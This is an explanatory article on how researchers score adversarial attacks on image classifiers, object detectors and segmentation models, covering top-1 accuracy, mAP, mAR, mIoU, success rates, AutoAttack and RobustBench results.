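# Measuring adversarial attacks on vision models with top-1 accuracy, mAP, mAR, global correct rate and mIoU

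## How an attack on a vision model is scored

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, usually too small for a person to notice, that an attacker computes to make a vision model err. Researchers mostly measure the damage with the score they already use to grade the model. They run the test on the original images, run it again on the perturbed ones, and report how far the score fell. They use top-1 accuracy for image classifiers, mean average precision and mean average recall for object detectors, and global correct rate and mean intersection over union for semantic segmentation models.

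### Three models and one street photograph

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) introduced Cityscapes, a collection of photographs of urban road scenes from 50 cities. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 5,000 of these images have high-quality labels for individual pixels.

A classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score, perhaps "street", for the whole photograph. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. For example, it might return a car at the left edge with confidence 0.97 and a pedestrian near the kerb with 0.61. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. At the full Cityscapes resolution of 2048 by 1024, that is about 2.1 million predictions for one photograph, each drawn from 19 classes. Two pedestrians who overlap in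 the picture should get two boxes from the detector, but the segmentation model merges them into one region of "person" pixels.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), writes the attacked image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ the perturbation. The attacker looks for the δ that changes the model's output most while staying within a size limit ε, the perturbation budget. The usual budget caps the change at each pixel. Ordinary digital images store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight steps. In one of the survey's examples, a classifier correctly labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but a perturbation of at most 4/255 changes the label.

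An attacked score means very little without its budget. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (Arnab, Miksik and Torr, 2017), an early study of segmentation, tried eight budgets between 0.25 and 32 brightness steps. The smallest caused errors in every network tested, and at 32 anyone could see the perturbation. Some attacks limit the area of the change rather than its strength, so the attacker can repaint a small square of the image as strongly as he likes.

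### Hits, false alarms and misses

Suppose the photograph contains ten labelled cars and the detector reports twelve car boxes, eight of which fit a labelled car. Those eight are true positives (TP). The four boxes that fit nothing are false positives (FP), and the two cars without a fitting box are false negatives (FN). Two ratios follow:

- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 8/12, or 67%: how many of the reported cars are real;
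- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 8/10, or 80%: how many of the real cars the detector found.

A predicted box "fits" a labelled one if their intersection over union (IoU) is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose both boxes measure 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far right. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total, so the IoU is 0.67. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for finding the weak spots of vision models, gives 0.5 as the typical threshold, so this box passes. If it were 40 pixels too far right, the IoU would be 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, and it would fail.

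*Zephyron* (2026), a design for a robot that surveys its surroundings by camera, counts unmatched boxes as false positives and unmatched objects as false negatives, so a box displaced too far to match its object adds one of each. Each labelled object can yield only one true positive, so a second box on the same car is also a false positive. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains that the class must match too, so a perfectly placed box labelled "bus" over a car is wrong. An attacker can therefore lower a detector's score by displacing, duplicating or relabelling boxes, without removing any.

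For segmentation, the same counts apply to pixels. If a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900 pixels as "person", 800 of them correctly, there are 800 true positives, 100 false positives and 200 false negatives. IoU is TP / (TP + FP + FN), which here is 800/1,100, or 0.73. Precision is 89% and recall is 80%. IoU is lower than both because its denominator includes false positives and false negatives.

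For classifiers, top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the labelled one. For detectors, mean average precision (mAP) is the area under each class's precision-recall curve, averaged over classes and often over several IoU thresholds. Mean average recall (mAR) is the recall reached with a capped number of boxes per image, averaged over IoU thresholds and classes. The cap is 1, 10 or 100 in the table of metrics in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. For segmentation models, global correct rate is the share of all labelled pixels that get the right class, and mean intersection over union (mIoU) usually means the pixel IoU averaged over classes.

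### The clean score, the attacked score and the drop

The common procedure is to compute the model's score on the original test images (the clean score), perturb every image within the budget, compute the same score again (the attacked score), and report the difference. Guo and colleagues list the "mAP drop" for detectors and the "mIoU drop" for segmentation models among the standard measures.

A drop in score can be absolute or relative to the clean score, and the two measures can rank attacks differently. Suppose one attack takes a model from 80% to 40%, and another takes a different model from 40% to 10%. The first causes the larger absolute drop, 40 points against 30, but the second causes the larger relative drop, 75% against 50%. If a paper reports only one kind of drop, that choice can determine which attack looks stronger.

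Papers that compare models tend to prefer the relative form. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (2020) calls it unreasonable to compare the absolute scores of attacked models whose clean scores may differ, and divides attacked mIoU by clean mIoU instead. Arnab and colleagues had already used this ratio, which they called "IoU Ratio" (one minus the relative drop), also because clean accuracy varied. Most of their networks had similar clean scores, and the ratio and the absolute score typically ranked them alike. The two measures also agree when the model with the lower clean score has the higher attacked score. PSPNet, their most accurate network on clean images, had a lower attacked IoU than a version of Deeplab v2 at every budget they tried, so it did worse by either measure.

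But a ratio can make a bad model look better than it is. A model that falls from 20% to 16% keeps four fifths of its score, while one that falls from 80% to 60% keeps only three quarters, even though the second still scores much higher under attack. If a paper reports both the clean and the attacked score, readers can calculate the difference or the ratio themselves.

Some researchers instead fix the attack's success rate and measure how large a perturbation it needs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, report the smallest mean squared pixel change that fools a classifier on 90% of the attacked images. For ResNet-50 on 64-by-64-pixel food photographs, this was 0.0000135 after ordinary training and 0.000316 after training on perturbed images, about 23 times as much. This is a sensible measure of robustness,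 but it cannot be compared with a fall in accuracy at 8/255. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) criticizes the practice of grading some attacks by success at a fixed budget and others by median perturbation size.

### The choice of the right answer

Every score needs a reference, the answer that counts as correct, which people normally supply. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts an adversarial patch of 150 by 150 pixels in a corner of each image. When the attacker only wants to cause errors, the paper computes mIoU between the model's output and the human label map. One of its models has a mIoU of 48.25% on clean images from a dataset with 150 classes, so its score under attack reflects the mistakes it already makes without the patch as well as any damage the patch does.

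The alternative is to treat the model's own prediction on the clean image as the truth. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) does this for attacks that perturb the background of a street scene to make a network mislabel the cars. It computes mIoU between the predictions before and after the attack. A clean image therefore always scores 1.00, because its prediction is compared with itself, although the paper's five networks reach an mIoU of only 0.64 to 0.73 on clean images against the ground-truth labels. When the perturbation stays at least 150 pixels away from any moving object, FCN, the oldest of the five, also scores 1.00. This means that the attack changed nothing, but it doesn't show whether FCN had labelled the cars correctly.

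Work on the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines whatever object a user clicks on, commonly scores an attack by comparing the model's output with its own clean prediction. *Attack-SAM* (2023) states that mIoU equals 1 when the perturbation is zero, and reports a fall to 0.0487 under its strongest attack. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) calls the model's clean mask the "ground truth", which most readers will take to mean human labels. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) also defines IoU by ground-truth pixels, but its table lists 1.00 for both pixel accuracy and mIoU at zero perturbation. Segmentation models do not normally agree with human annotators at every pixel, so the clean prediction was very probably the reference here too. At the strongest setting, pixel accuracy falls to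 0.49 and mIoU to 0.10.

The same attack can get different scores depending on whether the reference is human labels or the model's clean predictions. For example, if a classifier gets 80 of 100 images right, an attack might change its answer on 50 of them, making 40 right answers wrong and two of the other ten right. Accuracy then falls from 80% to 42% against human labels, and from 100% to 50% against the clean predictions, where the two corrections also count as errors.

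In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what the attacked prediction is compared with. It can be compared with the model's clean prediction, the true label of the original image, or the true label of the *perturbed* image. All three comparisons give the same result if the model was right about the original image and the perturbation doesn't change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that this is nearly the case for an accurate classifier and a small perturbation budget. A segmentation network with a clean mIoU of 0.65 clearly doesn't meet the first condition. Patches make the second condition doubtful, because the pixels under a patch no longer show what the annotator saw there. Yuan and colleagues leave those pixels out when they compute pixel accuracy.

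### Scores and success rates

All five metrics measure a model's performance by comparing its output with a reference. An attack success rate (ASR) instead measures the share of cases in which the attacker reached a stated goal. Papers differ in the goal they use and the cases they count.

An attack may aim to cause any error (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) reports a "fooling rate" for any change of label and a "targeted success rate" for changes to the attacker's chosen label. If the attacker wants the model to label a stop sign "speed limit" and it outputs "umbrella", the attack counts only toward the fooling rate.

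Guo and colleagues calculate the attack success rate (ASR) by dividing successes by the total number of adversarial examples. Taken literally, this formula gives a classifier with 80% accuracy an ASR of 20% on unmodified images if any misclassification counts as a success. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, avoids the problem by counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. *SAM Meets UAP* (2023) describes a fooling rate that counts every changed label, on the assumption that the predictions on the clean images were correct.

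Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same restriction as *SAIPAS*, attack only the images that the model had right, and derive a simple link between the two kinds of number:

attacked accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Under this definition, ASR equals the relative drop in accuracy. With the earlier figures, a fall from 80% to 40% gives an ASR of 50%, and a fall from 40% to 10% gives an ASR of 75%.

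The link breaks once the attacker has a particular error in mind. In one test by Nakka and Salzmann the goal was to relabel moving objects as the nearest background class, using only background pixels at least 50 pixels away. After the attack a network called PSANet kept an overlap of 0.11 with its clean prediction, and another, DANet, kept 0.13. By that score PSANet came off slightly worse. But the attacker's label appeared on 71% of the targeted pixels in PSANet and on 81% in DANet, so DANet was the easier one to steer. (The highest success rates in these tables are 90%, because the authors stopped each attack when it reached that level.)

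A high mIoU can mean that an attack worked, if it is computed against the attacker's target instead of the correct labels. Yuan and colleagues also ran targeted attacks in which the attacker draws up a false label map, such as a pattern of stripes, and they computed mIoU between the model's output and that map. One model with a clean mIoU of 45.37% against human labels reached 85.11% against the attacker's stripes. Their defence lowered the second figure to 48.27%, which is an improvement. A higher mIoU also means a more successful attack in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)* (2023), while in *Attack-SAM* a lower mIoU means a stronger attack.

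## Top-1 accuracy: standardised attacks on image classifiers

Image classifiers are the simplest case to score, because each image has one label and the model gives one answer. For N test images, where xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label and f_k(x) the score that the model computes for class k:

top-1 accuracy = (number of images with argmax_k f_k(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / N

"Argmax" means the class with the highest score. Ideally, accuracy under attack would be the share of images that the model gets right under *every* perturbation within the budget, but there are too many to try. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each. An attack therefore searches for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image, and if it finds none, the image counts as correct. A better search might still have found one, so accuracy measured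 under any attack is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy for those images.

### Four attacks on every image

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks with fixed settings. Two of them follow the model's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the pixels does the most damage. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and needs only the model's output scores. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. (Researchers have since built similar ensembles for segmentation models.)

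The four attacks can give very different results on the same model. One of the defended models in the paper classified 93.52% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy was 89.48% under the first gradient attack, 35.82% under the random search, and 0.00% under the second gradient attack. Anyone who had run only the first attack would have thought the model almost fully robust. On another model, accuracy was 20.44% under the strongest single attack and 18.50% under all four combined, because the attacks succeeded on partly different images.

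The first attack can fail because a very confident model has gradients so close to zero that the computer rounds them to zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this by dividing all of one model's class scores by the same constant, which doesn't change its predictions. A standard attack that had been nearly useless then reduced the model's accuracy much further, showing that the original score was high because the attack had failed.

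### How far the claimed scores fell

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with fixed outputs and compared their accuracy under attack with the figures their creators had claimed. Accuracy was lower than claimed for 48 models, by more than 10 points for 13 of them and more than 30 points for eight. In the worst case, a model for handwritten digits fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero. The one exception differed by 0.03 points, and its creators had restarted their own attack 180 times. In nine further tests on models with random components, accuracy was lower than claimed every time, by more than 10 points in seven.

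Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, so noise may explain a difference of a point or two, but not one of 30 points.

For a few models, mathematical proofs show how close AutoAttack comes to the true worst case. They establish that no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify certain images, and the share of such images is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. One digit classifier has a proven lower bound of 93.32% and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its worst-case accuracy is at most 0.64 points below the AutoAttack figure. But its creators trained it specifically to make such proofs possible, and most models have no proof.

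The bound can be loose. The model whose accuracy AutoAttack reduced from a claimed 52.4% to 18.50% later fell to 7.40% under further runs of two of the same four attacks, with 30 restarts of the random search.

### The leaderboard in 2026

That last figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built on AutoAttack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's standard tool. RobustBench generally excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop in the prediction step, because such features often make a model harder to attack without making it much more robust. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence. Its CIFAR-10 table therefore has separate columns for AutoAttack accuracy and "best known" accuracy,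 the lowest from any accepted test.

These were leading entries in spring 2026, with an ordinarily trained model for comparison. ImageNet is a much larger collection with 1,000 classes.

| Test and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Best known attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
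| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MIMIR Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0.00% |

Almost all the leading models use adversarial training, in which a model is attacked during training and learns from the perturbed images. Scale has also helped. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) links earlier CIFAR-10 records to 50 million extra training images, and the current leader used 300 million synthetic ones.

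The MeanSparse rows illustrate why the second column exists. *MeanSparse* (2024) introduced a modification for trained models and claimed that it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, both records. An attack adapted to the modification reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench now gives 58.92% for ImageNet. Both are slightly below the scores of the unmodified models. Another CIFAR-10 entry fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when researchers tested it with perturbations computed on the model it was based on.

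Which model ranks first depends on the column used. Bunzel (2026) ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy alone in *VanillaBench*, and so names the two MeanSparse models as the most robust. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leader in this table isn't necessarily the most robust model that exists.

Small gaps between leaderboard entries mean little. The example ImageNet command in the RobustBench documentation uses 5,000 images, and the difference between the first two ImageNet entries would amount to six images in a set of that size. Scores also depend on which images are sampled. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images, and one WideResNet-50-2 scored 40.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 38.14% on the leaderboard.

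The same paper also gives scores under PGD, a single standard gradient attack, run with 100 steps. Eleven of the models scored between 2.3 and 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. These drops are far smaller than the collapses of 2020, but they still changed the ranking. Another WideResNet-50-2 scored higher than a small XCiT network under PGD (48.4% to 46.0%) but lower under AutoAttack (42.4% to 43.1%).

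The drop from clean to attacked accuracy also doesn't show how much clean accuracy was lost by adding the defence. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. Absolute drops, like relative ones, can also make a weak model look better than it is. One CIFAR-10 model with proven robustness falls 12 points, from 44.73% to 32.64%, while the leading model falls 20 points but still classifies more than twice as many attacked images correctly.

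### From accuracy to success rate

Attack papers often report a success rate where defence papers report accuracy. The formula of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues converts one into the other, but it covers only attacks on images that the model had right. An attack on the whole test set may also turn some wrong answers into right ones by accident. If A is the clean accuracy, s the success rate on initially correct images and r the share of initially wrong images that become right, then:

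attacked accuracy = A(1 − s) + (1 − A)r

If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly (A = 0.80) and an attack breaks 75% of those (s = 0.75), 20 images remain correct. With r = 0, attacked accuracy is 0.20. With r = 0.05, one of the 20 initially wrong images becomes right, and attacked accuracy is 0.21. The r term matters more for weak models. With A = 0.40 and the same s and r, it raises attacked accuracy from 0.10 to 0.13.

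Under AutoAttack, r is zero because it attacks only images the model classified correctly. Croce and colleagues give an example with 50 images and two of the four attacks. The model classifies 46 images correctly. The first attack breaks 19 of them and the second breaks one of the remaining 27, which leaves 26 of 50 correct, or 52%. The attack success rate is 20/46, or 43%.

An attack that perturbs every image can have an r above zero. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) defines an untargeted attack as one that pushes the model away from the class it predicted. If that prediction was wrong, the attack may well push the model to the correct class.

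When r = 0, the success rate is simply the relative drop. An attacked accuracy of 0.20 therefore means a success rate of 75% against a model that began at 80%, but only 67% against one that began at 60%. For the leaders in the table, the success rate is 21% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on ImageNet. The two attacked accuracies are 14 points apart, mostly because the ImageNet model makes more mistakes to begin with. (The ImageNet budget is also half as large, so even the success rates don't show which model is more robust.)

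### Changed answers and chosen answers

The fooling rate also counts changed predictions on images that the model already had wrong. In the earlier example of 100 images, the attack made 60 of the 80 correct predictions wrong. If it also changes 10 of the 20 predictions that were already wrong, nine to a different wrong class and one to the right class, the fooling rate is 70%. But accuracy falls by only 59 points, from 80% to 21%, because the nine changes between wrong classes don't affect it and the one correction raises it.

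Accuracy alone therefore can't determine the fooling rate. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% and r = 0, anywhere from 60% to 80% of the predictions could have changed.

Top-1 accuracy does not measure how often an attack produces the class the attacker wanted, because it depends only on whether each answer matches the label. Suppose two attacks each cut accuracy on 100 images from 80% to 20%. The first makes the model answer "speed limit" for all 60 newly misclassified images, and the second spreads the wrong answers over dozens of classes. An attacker who wanted "speed limit" succeeded 60 times with the first attack and perhaps once or twice with the second, but top-1 accuracy is 20% for both.

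Malinin and Gales note that a system's designer doesn't know whether an attack was targeted, and may therefore count any change of prediction as a success for the attacker. They also consider classifiers with a detector that flags suspicious images. An attack on such a classifier has to both change the prediction and escape the detector, and they propose a "joint success rate" that requires both. Plain top-1 accuracy would count a wrong answer as an error even if the detector had flagged the image.

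AutoAttack uses target classes, but only to find an error of any kind. Two of its four attacks aim in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. Those are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 in ImageNet, so an ImageNet result gives very little evidence about whether an attacker could make the model predict a particular class.

### Which errors count, and how much

ImageNet has more than a hundred classes for breeds of dog. If a perturbation makes a model call a beagle a foxhound, top-1 accuracy falls by the same amount as if the model had called the beagle a lorry, even though the lorry error is much worse for many uses.

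Researchers can weight errors by severity. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so they can measure how far apart two classes are and penalise confusion between distant classes more heavily. If the penalty is 0.1 for labelling a dog as the wrong breed and 1 for labelling it as a lorry, then 60 new errors in 100 images add 0.06 to the average penalty per image if all are wrong breeds, and 0.60 if all are lorries.

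Weighting errors by severity is reasonable but has two problems. First, somebody has to choose the weights, and similarity in meaning doesn't make an error safe. Signs for 30 and 80 kilometres per hour are close in any hierarchy of concepts, but a car that confuses them is dangerous. Second, an attack that stops at the first error will probably find a mild one. AutoAttack targets the classes that the model already ranks as most likely, which for a beagle are mostly other dogs. A severity-weighted score on its images could badly underestimate what an attacker who wanted the label "lorry" could do. A fair test would need an attack that searches for the most severe error.

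Incomplete or wrong labels can also distort top-1 accuracy under attack. If a photograph of a desk with a laptop on it is labelled "desk", AutoAttack records a success when a perturbation changes the model's prediction to "laptop", although that is also correct. If an annotator labelled a photograph of a wolf "husky", a model that correctly predicts "wolf" is scored as wrong before any attack begins, while a model that predicts "husky" is scored as right until an attack changes its prediction to "wolf". Accepting several labels per image would fix the first problem, but the second requires relabelling. Neither matters much when a model's accuracy falls from 76% to zero, but a handful of doubtful labels could easily reverse the order of two models that are six images apart.

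### One budget is one point on a curve

Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier called JEM-0 at two perturbation budgets. Its accuracy fell from 92.82% on clean images to 42.55% at 4/255 and 6.36% at 8/255. The success rate, meaning the share of correctly classified images that the attack changed to a wrong answer, was 54% at the smaller budget and 93% at the larger. Readers who saw only one of these results might call the model moderately robust or broken, depending on the budget.

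The ranking of two models can also change as the perturbation size grows. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ordinary model in the table scores 94.78% and the robust leader 93.68%. At 8/255, the ordinary model scores 0% and the robust leader 73.71%. Their accuracy curves cross somewhere in between, but a single attacked score doesn't show where.

One remedy is to plot accuracy against budget. Malinin and Gales describe the equivalent plot for attackers, of success rate against perturbation size, as typical. Another is to find the smallest successful perturbation for each image, as FAB tries to do. The two approaches give the same information if they measure perturbation size in the same way. Each image has a smallest perturbation size that makes the model wrong, which is zero if the model already misclassifies it. Accuracy at budget ε is the share of images for which this size is greater than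 ε, and the median size is the budget at which accuracy passes 50%.

JEM-0's accuracy is already under 50% at 4/255, so its median must be below 4/255. A better attack could only lower the accuracy, so it wouldn't change this conclusion. The CIFAR-10 leader still has 73.71% accuracy at 8/255, so its median appears to be above 8/255, but a better attack could show that it is not.

Even a full curve measures accuracy under only one kind of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model, which scores zero under AutoAttack, classified 74.4% correctly. The other three, which score between 49% and 60% under AutoAttack, managed only 22.0% to 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case for these three, and adversarial training improves accuracy on average across the other distortions in that test set, such as noise and blur.

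## mAP and mAR: attacks that hide, invent or rename objects

An attacker can delete boxes from a detector's output (a vanishing attack), add boxes (fabrication) or change their class names (mislabelling). Mean average precision (mAP) scores all the boxes for a test set with one number, and all three attacks lower it.

### From a list of boxes to one number

Researchers compute average precision (AP) for one class at a time. For cars, they collect every "car" box that the detector returned on any test image, and then:

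1. sort the boxes by confidence, highest first;
2. go down the list and mark each box as a true or false positive at the chosen IoU threshold (if two boxes fit the same car, the more confident one is the true positive);
3. compute precision and recall after each box, for the list up to that point;
4. replace the precision at each recall level with the highest precision at that level or any higher one (interpolation);
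5. average the result over recall from 0 to 1, with zero for levels that the detector never reaches.

If Rₖ is the recall after the k-th box, and R₀ is zero, then:

AP = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × (highest precision at any recall ≥ Rₖ)

The mAP is the mean of this number over all classes.

Suppose an image contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, four of them fit a car.

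| Confidence | Fits a car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | yes | 3/3 = 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | no | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | yes | 4/5 = 0.80 | 1.00 |

Precision is 1 for the first three quarters of the recall range and 0.80 for the last quarter, so AP = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95.

The two main benchmarks, PASCAL VOC and COCO, follow slightly different rules. PASCAL VOC, the older one, has 20 classes and an IoU threshold of 0.5. Until 2009 its organisers averaged precision at 11 recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on), and from 2010 they used every level at which recall changes, as in the formula above. COCO has 80 classes and samples 101 recall levels. The number of levels makes little difference in this example, where AP is 0.945 with 11 levels and 0.950 with 101.

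COCO's other rule, which matters much more, is to repeat the calculation at ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and average the results. A slightly misplaced box therefore counts at some thresholds and not at others. For YOLOv3, a widely used detector, *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2020) reports 56.4% at a threshold of 0.5 and 33.4% averaged over all ten. Papers use "mAP" for either number.

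For mean average recall (mAR), COCO counts only the most confident boxes in each image, up to a cap of 1, 10 or 100. In the example, at an IoU of 0.5, recall is 0.25 with a cap of 1 and 1.00 with a cap of 10 or 100.

### Removing, adding and renaming boxes

If an attack removes the two most confident boxes from the example, it leaves 0.7 (true), 0.6 (false) and 0.5 (true). Recall falls to 0.50. Precision is 1 at a recall of 0.25 and 2/3 at a recall of 0.50, so AP falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.667 = 0.417.

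Now suppose the attack leaves all five boxes unchanged and adds four false ones, each with a confidence of 0.95. The first true box is now fifth in the list, where precision is 1/5. Precision peaks at 4/9 at the end of the list, and interpolation applies that value to the whole curve, so AP is 0.444, but recall is still 1.00.

The first attack hid half the cars and the second invented four, but the two AP scores differ by less than 0.03. AP alone doesn't show whether the detector is missing real cars or reporting imaginary ones, but recall clearly does.

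However, invented boxes leave recall unchanged only while the correct boxes still fit under the cap. With a cap of 1, the four false boxes reduce recall from 0.25 to zero because the only box counted is now false. A hundred false boxes at 0.95 would do the same with a cap of 100.

AP can also fail to reflect invented boxes. If the four false boxes have a confidence of 0.4 instead of 0.95, they rank below every true box and AP stays at 0.95, as it would with four thousand such boxes. A system that acts on every box with a confidence above 0.3 would still react to all of them.

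Renaming objects can lower AP for two classes. Suppose the attack changes the two most confident boxes from "car" to "bus". Car AP is 0.417 and recall is 0.50, the same as if the boxes had been removed, but the bus class gains two false positives. If the test set contains one bus, in another image, and the detector found it with a confidence of 0.7, bus AP falls from 1 to 1/3. mAP over the two classes then falls from 0.975 to 0.375, compared with 0.708 if the attack had only removed the boxes. mAR is 0.75 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish hidden objects from renamed ones.

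### Lower confidence, same AP

Suppose an attack halves every confidence in the original list, to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. The order of the boxes is the same, so AP is still 0.95 and recall is still 1.00. But a system that acts only on boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5 now detects no objects.

Changing the boxes' confidence scores has no effect on AP if their ranking stays the same. Since the evaluation sorts each class separately, an attack could halve the score of every pedestrian box and leave the car scores unchanged without affecting mAP.

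An attack that lowers confidences leaves mAP unchanged only if it lowers them evenly across images, because the evaluation sorts the boxes of all images together. If only the two most confident boxes in the example lose half their confidence, they drop below the false one and AP falls to 0.85. Detectors also usually discard boxes below a very low confidence threshold before the evaluation starts, and those boxes no longer count towards AP. A real attack probably wouldn't rescale confidences evenly enough to leave mAP unchanged, but the fall in mAP could be much smaller than the loss in a working system.

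Researchers who test physical attacks often set a confidence threshold for this reason. *Attack Anything* (Lian, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reports mAP for attacks on image files. For tests with real objects in front of an LED screen that displays the perturbation, it reports a detection rate, by default counting only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.25.

### Near zero under every attack

In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) attacked five detectors trained on PASCAL VOC and one trained on COCO, testing each of the three goals separately. The detectors included YOLOv3 and SSD, which predict boxes in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. They ran their attack, TOG, for ten steps with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 on the entire test set (4,952 images for PASCAL VOC).

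The mislabelling attack came in two versions. One aimed to rename each object as the wrong class to which the detector had given the highest confidence on the clean image, and the other as the class with the lowest. These are the mAP scores in per cent:

| Detector | Clean | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (likeliest class) | Mislabelling (least likely class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
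| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 71.84 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300 | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512 | 79.83 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet (COCO) | 54.16 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

Every attacked score is below 7%. On the first detector, hiding everything and inventing objects gave similar scores, 0.32% and 0.25%. Ranking the scores doesn't identify the attack either, because the vanishing attack left the highest score on both SSD models and the lowest on Faster R-CNN. An untargeted version of TOG, which tried to cause any kind of error, produced scores between 0.43% and 3.52%.

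The fabrication scores are surprisingly low. If the detector still found every real object, AP would be at least the share of its boxes that are correct, so an AP of 0.25% would take about 400 boxes for each real object. That is possible, since these detectors evaluate thousands of candidate boxes per image. But the attack may also have displaced or suppressed the correct boxes. Chow and colleagues give no recall figures for these attacks, and mAP alone can't show whether this happened.

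They counted the boxes that three of the detectors returned at different confidence thresholds, and the counts distinguished the attacks. The vanishing attack left far fewer boxes than on clean images at every threshold, so it did more than rescale the confidences. Fabrication produced far more boxes than on clean images, and mislabelling produced almost the same number.

### What counts as a success

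Chow and colleagues also defined a success rate for each goal:

- **Vanishing:** the share of boxes on the clean images that no box on the attacked images overlaps sufficiently.
- **Fabrication:** the share of images on which the detector returns more boxes after the attack than before.
- **Mislabelling:** the share of boxes on the clean images that the detector still reports in nearly the same place, but with the class name that the attacker chose.

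The first and third are rates per object, the second is a rate per image, and all three use the detector's own clean output as the reference instead of human labels. Here are the first two rates for the four-car example, for a system that ignores boxes with a confidence below 0.5:

| Change to the list | Recall | Relative drop in AP | Vanishing rate | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two most confident boxes removed | 0.50 | 56% | 40% | 0% |
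| Four false boxes added at 0.95 | 1.00 | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| All confidences halved | 1.00 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 40% is two boxes out of five, because this definition counts the false box on the clean image as an object. It would be 50% as a share of the four labelled cars.

The fabrication rate is rather crude. One extra box on an image counts as much as a hundred extra boxes, and an attack that hides three real cars and invents two others scores zero because the total number of boxes has fallen.

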